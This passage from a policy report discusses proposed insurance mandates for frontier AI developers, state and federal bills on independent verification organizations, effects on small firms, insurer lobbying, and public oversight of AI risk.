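LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that both houses approved the final version of SB 813, California's bill on IVOs, on August 30 and that the governor signed it on September 9. Weil's July 2026 statement that the bill had failed is therefore out of date.

The law is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It sets requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence. An earlier version would have let certified developers earn protection from some lawsuits, but McNerney's office doesn't list this among the law's provisions. The governor also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

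In the spring of 2026, Connecticut approved a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Weil writes that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five of them, and that their certification would help a company defend itself in court without fully protecting it. This gives companies a reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

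Other federal proposals use different assessors. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, shared privately by Anthropic, under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test AI products. President Trump suggested at the time that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

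None of the summaries of these state laws and federal proposals mentions a duty for developers to carry insurance. Researchers and insurers promote a mandate for frontier developers, but legislators still do not appear close to adopting one.

### Small companies and large ones

A mandate could make it harder for new companies to compete with established ones. A fixed $2 billion requirement would be a minor expense for Alphabet but impossible for many start-ups to meet. Allowing developers to insure themselves through captives would worsen the imbalance, because only the largest could easily do so.

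Legislators could exempt smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its revenue and spending thresholds. But small companies are less likely to have the assets to pay a court judgment, so an exemption would excuse the developers for which the traditional argument for compulsory insurance is strongest. In Texas, the environment benefited when a bond requirement drove out many small oil companies.

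Trout suggests that the required cover might rise with a developer's level of activity. A company that trained one moderately powerful model would then need less insurance than one that ran thousands of agents. This seems fairer than a fixed amount, but legislators would have to choose a measure of activity that tracked the danger. A small developer testing a very capable agent could still need more cover than it could afford, which would force legislators to choose between competition and safety.

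### Insurers as lobbyists

Insurers might also lobby against the liability that makes their policies valuable. If a court or legislature makes developers liable for more kinds of harm, insurers may have to pay claims that their prices didn't account for. US insurers supported limits on lawsuits in the 1980s after liability claims rose. An insurance pool that covered every frontier developer would be a well-informed lobbyist, and the developers would probably support its lobbying.

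On the other hand, insurers can raise their prices at the next renewal, and companies with less liability need less insurance. Insurers may therefore object more to sudden changes than to strict rules. They have also campaigned for safety, as car insurers did for airbags. Legislators could reduce the conflict by setting clear liability rules along with the insurance mandate, so that insurers know what they are covering, though insurers could still ask for weaker rules later.

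### The effect on public oversight

A government that relies on insurers may not develop its own expertise. Schwarcz and Wolff say this happened in cybersecurity, where officials expected insurers to collect data on attacks. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff think mandatory reporting could have started twenty years earlier if the government hadn't left data collection to private companies.

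Under Weil's plan, the government would not need AI expertise to oversee insurers, which he sees as an advantage. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. But the plan also leaves public officials to monitor the most extreme risks, which would require AI experts.

The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and similar tools depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which no one could do after an existential catastrophe. It calls for licensing, independent testing and a legal power to stop dangerous work. Insurance can also encourage prevention, but it gives developers little reason to prevent losses too large for a premium to reflect.

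A mandate and public regulation could support each other if the government could use what insurers learned. For example, a law could require an insurer to tell the regulator when it canceled a developer's policy or found a serious weakness in the developer's containment. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar rule for IVOs, which would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The commerce secretary could then order the developer to stop using the model, while an insurer acting alone could only withdraw its cover.
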